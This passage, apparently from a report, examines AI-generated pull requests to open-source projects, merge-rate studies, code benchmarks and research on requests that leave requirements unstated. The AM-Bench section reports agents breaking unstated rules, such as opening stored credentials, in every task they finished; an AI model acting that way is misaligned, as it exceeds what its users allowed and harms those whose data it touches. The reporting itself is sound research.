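Employers also judge programmers by their public work, much of which is on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anyone can send an open-source project there a proposed change, called a pull request, which a maintainer merges into the project or rejects. A profile with many merged changes used to take years to build. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026) suspects that many people now build one by asking Claude to list interesting projects, find problems in them and submit fixes, which doesn't require using the software or caring about it.

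### Minutes to write, years to maintain

Contributors can generate changes to open-source code with an agent, a language model that can work through a task in many steps and run other programs. A contributor may type only "fix issue 412", and the agent then reads the project's code, edits the files, runs the tests, writes a description and submits the result. A maintainer has to read the change, decide whether it solves the right problem and fits the rest of the code, and ask for corrections. If the maintainer merges the change, the project has to keep it working for as long as anyone uses it, usually without the contributor's help.

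Wiles (2026), in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, writes that contributors used to have to carve their pull requests "out of granite with a chisel". That effort kept the numbers down. Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, reports that over about a year, the number and size of pull requests became overwhelming at Apache DataFusion, a database engine he helps maintain. Many had long descriptions of the code but little explanation of the problem it was meant to solve. When Lamb commented on one, he often got what looked like an unedited AI reply within minutes. He sees no point in such exchanges, because he could give the same instructions to an agent himself.

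Suppose, for illustration, that a maintainer needs three hours to write a fix and half an hour to check one, whoever wrote it. Her own fix takes three and a half hours in total, enough time to check seven from outsiders, so checking theirs saves time if more than one in seven is good enough to merge. If an agent writes the fix for her in ten minutes, the total falls to 40 minutes, and checking outsiders' fixes saves time only if more than three in four are good enough. She then has less reason to check them, even if they are no worse than before.

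The example assumes that she already knows about the problem. Someone who uses the software every day may know about a fault she has never seen, and that information is valuable even if the attached code is not. Lamb used to give priority to newcomers, but he therefore now plans to spend his reviewing time on people who use his projects.

### How many, and how many get in

Amplifying (2026), which tracks the use of coding tools, found that 17.8 per cent of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on GitHub on 1 December 2026 carried some mark of an agent. The true share is higher, because people also submit agents' work under their own names without any mark. Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* mentions the same problem with its own counts.

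Estimates of how many pull requests agents open are rough. Claw Times repeats, by way of another website, a figure from The Information that agents opened more than 17 million in March 2026, up from about 4 million six months earlier. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* shows about 2.1 million in a week of late October, or only about 9 million a month. The two counts probably cover different things. Either way, most of these pull requests can't be slop from strangers, since many developers use agents on their own projects.

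The best data on acceptance come from AIDev, which contains 932,791 agent pull requests from 116,211 projects (*VeeReview*, 2026). *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) used the part that covers fairly popular projects. The pull requests date from January to July 2025.

| Written by | Pull requests merged or closed | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 20,993 | 85.8% |
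| People | 6,149 | 82.6% |
| Cursor | 1,347 | 74.6% |
| Claude Code | 380 | 71.3% |
| Devin | 4,673 | 55.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 3,891 | 55.0% |

Projects merged 77 per cent of agent pull requests, but only 58 per cent excluding those from Codex. These rates partly reflect how people use each agent. Devin can automatically close a pull request after a week without activity. In a sample that Nakashima and colleagues read, nearly a third of Devin's rejected pull requests had closed this way. Other pull requests were experiments that nobody intended to merge.

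A fairer comparison uses pull requests from the same people. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 567 pull requests made with Claude Code and 567 made without an agent. Both sets came from the same authors and projects, according to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). Maintainers merged 83.8 per cent of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0 per cent of the others, a real but small gap.

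The gap is much larger in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which compares 1,059 agent and 953 human pull requests that the same maintainers reviewed. Someone other than the author approved 35 per cent of the agent pull requests and 53 per cent of the human ones, and almost all of those approved were merged. But 61 per cent of the human pull requests that nobody else had approved were merged too, mostly because the author had permission to merge them. By these figures, about 25 of every 100 human pull requests were merged on their author's decision alone. An outsider using an agent can't do this, so comparing raw merge rates makes agents' code look worse than it is.

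Reviewers may also treat the same code differently depending on who submits it. In the crewAI project, one deletion stalled when it came from an agent's account but was accepted when a person submitted it. That may be prejudice, but a maintainer could also reasonably prefer a change submitted under a person's name, since that person can answer questions about it later.

### Reasons for turning them down

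Maintainers usually don't explain a rejection. In Nakashima and colleagues' sample of 654 pull requests, 69 per cent of the rejected agent pull requests and 62 per cent of the rejected human ones had no explanation. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected agent pull requests and found a clear technical failure in 35.7 per cent. Another 31.2 per cent failed for process reasons, such as duplicating other work or going stale, and the rest had no visible reason. Peralta and colleagues conclude that the agent's own errors were not the main cause of rejection, but such errors account for 53 per cent of the cases with a known reason.

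Most agent pull requests in these collections came from developers who were trying to get something done. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) looked for the ones that maintainers consider slop by searching 10,000 popular projects for pull requests with a term such as "slop" or "AI spam" in the title or label. It found 1,786 in 76 projects. The monthly number rose from a handful at most before autumn 2025 to 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May, then stayed about level until the data ended in July.

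These are minimum figures because most projects don't label slop. Some of the increase may come from the word becoming more popular. The AI library Transformers and the Python tool Click accounted for 42 per cent of the total. Maintainers merged fewer than 1 per cent of the labelled pull requests, but we can learn little from this because they mostly used the label for work they were rejecting.

The typical slop pull request added only 33 lines, and maintainers usually closed it within a day. Two thirds referred to a problem the project had already listed. Most of the 1,074 contributors sent just one such pull request, although one contributor sent 52.

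Maintainers most often gave no reason for the label. When they did, they objected 106 times that a fix did not solve the problem or that the resulting program could not be built. Complaints that a change was pointless (92) or made no sense to them (122) were together more common. Maintainers also objected that a change broke the project's rules on AI (141), duplicated an earlier submission (76), or simply looked AI-generated (117). A model that writes more accurate code would reduce complaints about failed fixes and builds, but it would not make a pointless change useful or, as curl's security reports showed, prevent duplicates.

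### Code that passes the tests

Software projects have automatic tests that run the program and check its results. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, examined how often a change that passes such tests is good enough to merge. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source projects. A model solves a problem if its change passes the tests.

METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of those projects review 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know which changes came from AI. They would have merged only 68 per cent of the human changes, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68 per cent, so a rate of 34 per cent became 50 per cent. Even after this correction, about half of the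 AI changes that had passed the tests would not have been merged.

As models improved, the reasons for rejection changed. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of changes that maintainers would have merged hardly rose, but many more passed the tests and failed only on quality, for instance because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. This can make more work for maintainers, because a person has to read the changes that automated tests don't reject. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, improved mainly in quality.

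The models had only one attempt at each problem, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the work. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. Sound changes can also fail tests because, as OpenAI points out, programmers often write tests to check one particular solution. METR found only one such case among 27 problems.

Cognition, the company behind Devin, built a benchmark called FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer would merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote the tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each, and decided which faults would make them refuse a change. Besides the usual tests, a program checks that the coding agent hasn't altered unrelated files. It also runs the agent's own tests on the old, faulty code, where they should fail. A language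 model judges style. A change scores zero if it has any fault that would make the maintainers refuse it. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the remaining criteria it meets.

In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout the program. When a warning had several lines, it sent the first line through the new function and printed the others directly. The user sees the same text either way, so no test of the program's current behaviour can catch the problem. But if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each will end up there, and the person who has to fix this may not be the one who merged the code.

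Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced the second version in October, with larger tasks and more conditions for merging. Some of these conditions test whether the agent notices things the request leaves out, such as a second copy of the bug elsewhere in the code. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5 per cent. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1 per cent, the highest score in Anthropic's comparison in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

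Maintainers could turn down fewer than 50.9 per cent of its changes. Each mergeable change scores at most 100 per cent and the rest score zero, so at least 49.1 per cent must have been mergeable. If the mergeable changes averaged 90 per cent, the true mergeable share would be about 55 per cent. A standard of 100 per cent is unrealistic even for people, since METR's maintainers would have refused a third of the changes their own projects had merged.

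Cheaper models do much worse on the harder version. Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6 per cent on the previous version to 45.5, while the score of Kimi K3, a cheaper Chinese model, fell from 44.2 to 17.7. The quality of the changes a project receives therefore depends heavily on which model the sender uses, and a sender making as little effort as possible may not pay for the best one.

Cognition, which sells a coding agent, keeps the tasks in the FrontierCode benchmark secret. This stops other companies from training their models on the tasks, but it also stops outsiders from checking the grading. Every task is something a maintainer wants done, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an agent told to "find something to fix" will propose a change nobody needs.

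At least one maintainer has seen a clear improvement. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI plays some part in 80 per cent of the pull requests to his terminal software. Within about a year, the fixes went from plainly wrong to roughly right. People who used to report a bug and wait for him to find a free evening can now send a patch. His experience may differ from that of the Transformers maintainers because most SwiftTerm contributors presumably use the software, and few people would pick it to impress an employer.

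### Bans, proof and limits

Some projects refuse all generated work. In November 2026, Open Source Says No, a website that tracks such bans, listed 22 projects, including the photo manager immich and the browser engine Servo. The stb project, a set of programming libraries, even rejects bug reports that AI has reviewed. Raskin and colleagues report that Codeberg, a smaller rival of GitHub, bans generated contributions in its terms of service.

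A ban saves maintainers time because they can close a pull request without judging the code's quality. But it is hard to enforce. In Raskin and colleagues' data, only 14 per cent of contributors said from the start that they had used AI, and another 2 per cent admitted it when a maintainer asked. A ban most easily excludes contributors who check their changes carefully and disclose that they used AI. *Reddit's r/opensource AI Ban Targets the Wrong Problem* (Smith, 2026) reports that Reddit's largest open-source forum drew similar criticism in October 2026 for restricting AI-generated projects.

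Other projects allow AI with conditions. Freqtrade, a trading program, requires contributors to disclose any use of AI. The maintainers of typescript-eslint, a code checker, accept generated code but want a person to write the description, and Transformers forbids AI in someone's first contribution. Refined GitHub, a browser extension, uses a bot to close pull requests that lack proof of testing, such as a screenshot or video. Anyone who has run the program can take a screenshot in seconds, and a maintainer can check it just as quickly. Screenshots will become weaker evidence as agents learn to run programs and take screenshots, though the change will still have been run at least once.

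Limits on the number of pull requests have become common too. DataFusion introduced one after some people opened more than ten in a day, and GitHub now offers limits to any project, as Moraes and Wolf (2026) explain in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. At curl, AI-assisted changes rose steeply after the flood of security reports. In October 2026 the project limited each person to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI. Stenberg wrote that contributors often answered questions with long generated explanations, and he suspected that some didn't understand what their agent had produced. He wanted them to get each change right before sending more.

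A limit of two makes people finish their work, and it suits a project whose contributors each submit several changes. But like Amazon's limit on new titles, it does little where many people send only one or two items each. This was the case at Transformers, where 298 people sent the 454 pull requests that maintainers labelled as slop.

Some projects screen contributors instead of code. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool called Vouch in early 2026 that lets a project turn away people no trusted member has vouched for. GitHub also lets maintainers limit pull requests to collaborators, the people they have already added to the project. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, accepts that such restrictions reduce the volume of submissions but doubts that they make software safer. When someone hid a backdoor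 in xz, a widely used compression tool, the malicious release came from an account the project already trusted.

Restricting outsiders can also leave a project short of maintainers years later, since many maintainers started by sending a small fix to a project where nobody knew them. Lamb thinks the loss is smaller than it used to be, because beginners can now learn more from an AI tool than from an overworked volunteer. That may be true of learning to program, but current maintainers will eventually need successors, and they don't get to know beginners who learn alone.

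### Will good code win?

All these measures treat poor generated code as a lasting problem. In *Slop Is Not Necessarily The Future*, Choi (2026) expects the market to solve it. His employer, Greptile, sells AI code review, so it benefits if companies believe code quality matters.

Choi starts from the idea that good code is simple and easy to change, so an agent working on it has less to read and write. AI companies charge by the token, a small piece of text, so good code is cheaper to generate and maintain. Choi expects developers to prefer whichever model helps them deliver reliable features fastest, which requires simple code. AI companies compete fiercely, so they will train their models to write simple code.

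He is probably right that simple code takes less work to maintain, but it doesn't always take less work to generate. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?* reports that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 commonly produced two or three times as much code as necessary. In one session, an agent took half an hour to write a few hundred lines and another four hours to shorten and simplify them. This is one programmer's experience, and better instructions helped.

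If four hours of tidying saves 20 minutes each time somebody changes the code, it breaks even after 12 changes. That is worthwhile for a company that expects to work on a product for years, but not for one trying out an idea that it will probably drop next month. A contributor who never returns after the merge gains nothing from the tidying, because the maintainers make the later changes.

Greptile's own figures show that the number of lines each developer produced rose from 6,032 to 20,972 between June 2025 and June 2026, and the median pull request grew from 68 changed lines to 122. They don't yet show code becoming more compact. The extra lines may reflect more features, and neither figure measures duplicated code or faults. But people or programs have to review about three and a half times as many lines per developer.

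Customers mostly see features, prices and failures rather than code, so messy code reduces a company's sales only once it causes delays or breakdowns they notice. Choi cites an analysis in which outages at software vendors have risen steadily since 2022. If bad code is the cause, customers have apparently put up with it for four years. But agents only became common in 2025, so the increase must have had other causes at first.

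His argument is stronger if the customer is the developer who chooses a model, because developers do see the code. Model makers also seem to care what developers think. Anthropic used FrontierCode to advertise Fable 5.2, which it probably wouldn't have done if no buyers of coding models wanted mergeable code. Choi acknowledges that AI companies earn money from every token, so they have some reason to tolerate long-winded code. But customers can also compare prices. On the first version of FrontierCode, GPT-5.5 scored lower than Claude Opus 4.8 but used as little as a quarter of the tokens, which Lu and colleagues considered a better balance of cost and ability.

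Open-source maintainers could benefit from competition between models even though they aren't the ones paying for them. Careless contributors use the same models as professional teams, so if demand from those teams leads to models that write tidy code by default, the contributors' changes will be tidy too. The changes may still be unwanted, because this competition gives nobody a reason to check whether a project needs a change before sending it.

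### Code that only agents can read

*The Art of Shipping Slopware*, an essay on an internet forum, rejects Choi's starting point. It argues that if agents will maintain the code, their ability to read it easily matters more than people's. Agents do best when everything they need is in one place, so they tolerate long and repetitive code that an experienced programmer would condense. On this view, rejecting their work as ugly wastes valuable human time on a standard that no longer matters.

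A reader replied that agents are still surprisingly bad at maintaining what they write. When the same calculation appears in five places, an agent asked to correct it easily finds one copy but misses the other four. FrontierCode 2.0 tests for this kind of mistake, and even the best models get only about half of the available points overall. Another reader worried that a company might discover too late that neither people nor agents can maintain its code.

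Others in the discussion thought this risk was small because a later, better model could rewrite the whole program. That is plausible if the program has a clear purpose and good tests. Rewriting a library like curl is harder, because other programs may rely on its undocumented quirks, and a rewrite could break those programs and still pass every test.

*AI generated code is slop, and that's a good thing* uses "slop" to mean predictable and unexciting, so it agrees with the forum essay less than it first seems to. Programmers have long praised boring code because the next person can understand it at once, which is close to what Choi means by good code. The post also argues that quality is only a means of delivering something useful quickly, year after year. Rough code is good enough for a script that someone will run once, because nobody will have to change it. But a maintainer who merges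 the same code into a library may have to look after it for ten years.

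## Requests that leave most of the intent unstated

A contributor who tells a coding agent to "fix issue 412" probably also wants a small change that follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else working. None of that is in the request. Such wishes are unstated requirements, and a result that fits the request as written but not what the asker wanted is a specification failure. These failures might outlast weak models, because no model can act on information it doesn't have. In steps, the argument is:

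1. People write short requests.
2. Most of what they want is not in the request.
3. A model can use only what it receives and what it can predict from that.
4. So some specification failures will remain, however capable models become.

The first two premises fit what people do. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, a model that searches the literature and writes a report with citations. They examined 203 cases in which a researcher read an answer and then reworded the question. In 176 of them, the final question included information missing from the first. The added information was most often the scope, such as a period or a population (45 per cent), followed by precise technical terms (37 per cent) and preferences about the answer (33 per cent). The study covers only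 questions that people reworded, so it doesn't show how often a first attempt is good enough.

The conclusion follows, but "some" could mean one request in three or one in a thousand, depending on what kind of information is missing. For example, a parent might ask a model for a school fair poster.

| What the request leaves out | Example | How a model could get it right |
|---|---|---|
| What convention predicts | The date and place should be in large type | Knowing what posters usually look like |
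| What files or past messages reveal | The fair has moved to the sports hall | Finding the head teacher's email |
| What only the asker knows | Many of the parents read little English | Asking |
| What the asker has not decided | Whether to invite the neighbours | Showing a draft and letting the parent choose |

A more capable model should do better on the first row, and on the second if it has access to the email and checks it. It can make a good guess on the third, but it has to ask to be sure. The fourth row has no unstated intent to find yet, because the parent may not think of the neighbours until they see the draft.

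### Ten guesses in a row

A model that usually guesses unstated requirements correctly will still often get at least one wrong when there are many of them. If a request leaves out ten requirements and the model guesses each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it satisfies all ten with probability p¹⁰. That is about 11 per cent when p is 80 per cent, about 60 per cent when p is 95 per cent, and about 90 per cent when p is 99 per cent.

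Better prediction therefore helps a lot, but only with things that a model can predict. Suppose nine of the ten are matters of convention, which the model gets right 99 per cent of the time, and the model has only a 50 per cent chance of guessing the tenth, which only the asker can settle. The chance of satisfying all ten is then 46 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if the model could guess the tenth as reliably as the others. Perfect guesses on the other nine would raise the 46 per cent only to 50.

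In practice, a model's guesses are correlated. If it misjudges the audience, it will probably get the tone, length and vocabulary wrong together. The misses are therefore concentrated in fewer results, and more results are entirely right than if the guesses were independent. People also tolerate a miss or two. So the formula illustrates the risk of long lists of requirements, but it doesn't accurately predict how often results will be acceptable.

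### What models fill in by themselves

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how well models fill such gaps when explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, they gathered possible requirements from published prompts, a model's suggestions and mistakes in earlier outputs. Three people then picked the important ones, leaving 20 per task. Each prompt stated ten of the 20. Automatic checks, which agreed with human judges 95.6 per cent of the time, then recorded which requirements the outputs met.

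In 41.1 per cent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. In many of the other cases, it met the requirement some of the time, since leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the success rate by only 22.6 per cent on average.

The models did best on unstated requirements that follow the strongest conventions. They reliably met 70.7 per cent of those about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9 per cent of those that apply only to some inputs, such as warning travellers about the weather. The reasoning model o3-mini reliably met 44.7 per cent of all unstated requirements, a fifth more than Llama 3.3, an open model. People who write prompts don't seem to know which requirements a model will meet without being told. When the researchers left out requirements from published prompts, models still reliably met 65.2 per cent of them.

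Relying on a model's habits is risky because they can change with a new version or a reworded prompt. When a developer released a new version of a model, success dropped by more than 20 per cent on 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, for example, outputs became 48 per cent less likely to be easy to skim. A model that is better on average can therefore be worse for someone who depended on something the old one happened to do. Success on unstated requirements also varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as success on stated ones.

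Models follow each requirement less reliably when a prompt states many of them. When a prompt contained a single requirement, the models followed it 98.7 per cent of the time. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o followed each one 85.0 per cent of the time on average, and Llama 3.3 only 79.7 per cent. If GPT-4o's misses were independent, it would satisfy all 19 in about 5 per cent of outputs. A few of the requirements conflicted, but the models also failed to follow some that didn't. GPT-4o's use of analogies and examples, for instance, fell by 81.3 per cent. Yang and colleagues used a program to find the most useful requirements to state and drop the rest, which raised accuracy by 3.8 per cent and shortened the prompts by more than 40 per cent.

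These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may handle long lists better, but someone still has to write the list. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on programming with AI, points out that a complete formal specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. A person who states everything they want therefore does much of the work that the model was supposed to save them.

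People also have to notice that a requirement exists. Suppose a seller generates thousands of product descriptions from a template. A certain mistake is possible for only a fifth of the products, and the model makes it in half of those cases, so each description has a 10 per cent chance of revealing the problem. By Yang and colleagues' formula, the seller has to read 29 descriptions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the mistake. A seller who reads the first five and publishes thousands more unread has a 41 per cent chance of seeing it.

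### The same wrong program ten times

An ambiguous request might produce a different answer each time, which would warn the user that the request left something out. Several methods for generating clarifying questions rely on this by having a model write a program several times and asking the user a question if the versions behave differently.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that the programs a model writes from the same underspecified request often behave identically. One task was to write a function that returns the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. The intended result was the largest whole number, but every function Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote returned the largest number, whether whole or decimal.

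Researchers tested Claude, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 32B on simple Python tasks that others had rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Each model wrote ten programs per task. In 50 to 73 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of rewriting, all ten programs did the same thing. In 23 to 55 per cent of the tasks, all ten were wrong in the same way, compared with 10 to 16 per cent for the original wording. Vague wording lowered scores much less on two other sets of tasks, whose descriptions included sample inputs and outputs, evidently because examples can replace much of the description.

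Some of these "wrong" programs are sensible, and a human programmer might have written them too. Settling on one reading is a good strategy for a model that has to guess. If 60 of 100 people who send the same request want A and 40 want B, a model that always delivers A satisfies 60 of them. A model that varied its answers in the same proportions would satisfy only 52 on average at the first attempt. Better models therefore won't necessarily vary their answers more.

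The 40 people who want B are worse off, though. With varied answers, 78 per cent of them would have got B within three attempts. With a model that always delivers A, they never get it, however many times they repeat the request. They also won't realise that the request was ambiguous unless they check the result closely enough to see that it isn't what they meant.

Richter and Papadakis also simulated the question-asking method with GPT-4.1 mini and a second model playing the user. On the ambiguous tasks, questions raised the share of correct programs from 36.4 to 51.3 per cent, compared with about 76 per cent for the original descriptions. Some of the gap remained because the ten programs agreed, so the model asked no question. In other cases the programs differed over a detail and the model asked about that, but all ten were based on the same, more basic misunderstanding.

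### Do newer models miss less?

The experiments of 2026 don't show newer models getting steadily better at meeting unstated requirements, although they also don't support the claim that capability makes no difference.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested the second kind of missing information, which an agent can find by looking. In one scenario, a user with a simulated iPhone asks an agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. In stereo, each person would hear only one channel. The phone's balance setting also favours the right ear, so the person with the left earbud would hear very little. The user mentions neither problem, but an agent that opens the audio settings can see and fix both.

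An agent passed each of the 205 scenarios only if it met every hidden requirement. GPT-4.1 passed 18.5 per cent, GPT-5 44.9, GPT-5.1 20.5, GPT-5.2 33.7 and GPT-5.2-pro 48.3. The newest model did best, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5. The absolute rates are a poor guide to performance on everyday requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. In a sample of partial failures, they found three main patterns, one of which was that agents acted without looking around first, a habit developers can probably train away.

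*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, on 48 computer tasks such as setting folder permissions or writing a sales report. Each task had one version with complete instructions and six in which something was vague or missing. With complete instructions, the agents completed 76.5 per cent of the tasks within the rules. The table gives the corresponding rates for the other six versions.

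| What the instructions left unclear | Vague | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Background, such as which data source to use | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Rules about what the agent may do | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The last figure is the clearest support for the argument. When nobody stated the rule, agents finished 77.5 per cent of the tasks, more than with complete instructions, but broke the rule in every task they finished. Some of the rules forbade opening protected profiles or stored credentials, which a careful employee might have left alone without instructions, so better judgement could help agents finish some tasks without breaking the rule. But an agent cannot obey a rule peculiar to one office if nothing it can read mentions that rule.

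GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were the best of five models when instructions were complete, but came fourth and fifth when something was unclear. Skill at well-described tasks therefore doesn't guarantee skill at badly described ones. The ranking may be a little unfair, because an agent that stopped to ask a question got no reply and usually failed.

The best evidence that newer models predict more of the unstated intent comes from *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on requests for 341 games, small apps and websites. The requests averaged 13 tokens, or about ten words. Each project also had a hidden document, with an average of 193 requirements. The model could question a simulated user and then had to write its own version of the document. It scored 1 for each requirement it included, 0 for each it left out and −1 for each it contradicted, and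 its result was the average of these scores.

Some of the simulated users answered only in broad terms. With these users, GPT-5.6 Sol asked about 15 questions, but the answers settled only about three requirements in total. It still scored 0.68, so it must have included at least 68 per cent of the requirements and predicted nearly all of those. Qwen3-235B, an open model from April 2025, scored 0.20 with the same users.

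That is a large improvement, but real wishes may be harder to predict than these. A language model wrote the hidden documents by working backwards from each project's test materials. Two of the researchers checked them, but the requirements may still be ones a model would think of. Even a model that met each requirement on a list of 193 with 99 per cent probability, independently, would meet all of them in only 14 per cent of projects.

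None of these experiments tested memory of earlier conversations with the same person. In principle, memory should help because it keeps a record of things that only the asker would otherwise know. If the parent mentioned last year that many families read little English, the model does not need to ask again. A file of instructions for coding agents can do the same for standards that a project's maintainers had not written down before. In both cases, somebody must have stated the wish once, and the model must judge whether it still applies, since the parent may want this year's poster for a different audience.

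A missing detail also may not cause a visible error. Wen and colleagues removed scope, technical terms or preferences from research questions and gave both versions to three research agents. The reports on the vaguer questions covered less of what the original asker needed, but their citations supported their claims about as well as those in the reports on the complete questions. The agents that did best on complete questions generally declined the most. The agents mostly did not indicate that anything was missing. Someone who checks every citation in such a report may find nothing wrong, even though it answers a different question from the one the asker had in mind.

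### A model that asks

Under the third premise, the request is final, but a model can ask the user for more information. If it asks the right questions, the result in the third row of the poster table becomes possible.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, showed how much this can achieve. They took 100 tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve with complete instructions and removed one or two details from each. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Claude solved 47 per cent of the incomplete tasks by itself and 78 per cent when it could question a simulated user. The gain depended on what was missing:

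| Missing detail | Solved without asking | Solved with a user to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge, such as jargon | 92% | 92% |
| The goal or deliverable | 42% | 73% |
| A data source, file or tool | 41% | 84% |
| A rule, threshold or method | 37% | 78% |

The first row is based on few tasks, but it fits the division into kinds. Claude could usually work out background knowledge itself, so asking about it added nothing. Asking often helped when Claude needed to know which threshold or file someone had in mind, because it could not work that out alone.

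Newer models aren't reliably better at asking for missing information. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) deleted one to three necessary facts from each of 419 programming problems. A model could either write the program or ask about a missing fact. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards asking the right questions early, GPT-4o scored 0.22 and the much stronger GPT-5 scored 0.21. The problems needed an average of 1.65 questions each. GPT-4o asked 1.26, not all of them useful, and GPT-5 asked 0.70.

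GPT-5 still wrote more correct programs, with or without the missing facts:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the complete problem | 35.0% | 52.5% |
| Correct with facts missing, after a chance to ask | 27.2% | 41.1% |
| Share of the original score that remains | 78% | 78% |

GPT-5 was better at programming than the other model, but both lost the same fraction of their score when the request left out information, so GPT-5 was no better at making up for what was missing.

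How often a model asks questions seems to depend on its developer as much as on its ability. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of sessions with office tasks that lacked information, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, they asked their first question, on average, almost halfway through the work or later, when they might have to redo some of it. On the 100 tasks in the table for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97 per cent of attempts but gained only about half as much per question as Claude.

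Instructions can also change how often a model asks questions. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was either waiting to answer or very busy. It asked 266 questions when told the user was waiting and 124 when told the user was busy, over 300 attempts each, and its results were better when it asked more. If developers wanted models that ask more questions, they could probably build them quite soon.

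Getting a model to ask about a gap is harder when it has no reason to suspect one. When Fang and colleagues deleted three facts from a problem, models often asked about one and almost never about all three. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every question an agent asked had brought complete instructions, success would have risen from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent where the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 per cent where a rule was missing. A missing rule is harder for an agent to notice than a missing goal because the task still looks doable without it.

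Clarifying questions also depend on the user knowing the answers. Chen and colleagues based their simulated users on types found in real conversations between programmers and coding agents. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.84 with users who knew what they wanted and explained it in detail, 0.68 with vague users, and 0.66 with users who changed their minds. The last group resembles the undecided parent, who may find a quick draft more useful than another question.

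Questions also take up the user's time. GPT-5.6 Sol needed only two or three rounds with clear users, but about 15 with vague ones. That is reasonable for software that somebody will use for years. Someone who typed ten words to get a quick LinkedIn post will probably answer "you decide" by the second question, and the model will again have to guess what they want.

### Makers with nothing more to say

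In all these experiments, the asker had a definite wish that the result could miss. Many people who make slop may not have one.

Suppose two sellers each upload a photograph of the same rucksack, ask for a product description, and get the same 120 words about its sturdy zips and generous pockets. One of them runs an outdoor shop. She knows that the zips jam in frost and wanted the description to warn customers, because she is tired of handling returns. For her, the text is a specification failure. If the model had asked whether the rucksack had any weaknesses, she would have told it about the zips.

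The other seller lists 5,000 products that he has never handled. He wanted pages that turn up in search results and he got them, so for him the text isn't a specification failure, though it misleads the same shoppers in the same way. He couldn't answer a clarifying question from the model about a rucksack's weaknesses, and buying the rucksack to find out would cost more than the listing is likely to earn.

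The argument from unstated intent concerns what the maker wanted. Slop is a problem for the receiver, whose needs may appear neither in the request nor in the maker's mind. As far as outsiders can judge what the makers wanted, cases from earlier sections divide like this:

| Case | Specification failure? |
|---|---|
| The science teacher's slides, which left out material that the tests cover | Yes. A model with access to the tests could have included it. |
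| Descriptions of code changes that list details but not the purpose | Yes, if the programmer wanted reviewers to understand the change. Often only the programmer can supply the purpose. |
| The summer reading list with invented books | No. A request for books to read plainly means real ones, so this was an ordinary error. |
| The accurate 300-line report that an engineer forwarded unread | No. The engineer asked why the payment system failed and got the right answer. The colleague's needs never entered the request. |
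| The kitten in a pond of gummy bears | No. Its maker wanted views and got them. |

Models that predict users' intent better and ask better questions could reduce the first two kinds, and more accurate models would deal with the third. But the engineer's report and the kitten video gave their makers what they wanted, so even a model that understood its user perfectly would produce them.

It is unclear how much slop comes from people who want nothing more specific than what they asked for. Among pull requests that maintainers labelled as slop, complaints that a change was pointless or made no sense were more common than complaints that a fix didn't work. This pattern is more likely if many contributors told an agent to find something to fix than if most had run into a problem and described it badly. If an agent asked such contributors which fault had been causing them trouble, they would have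 none to name.

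## Why generated prose reads alike

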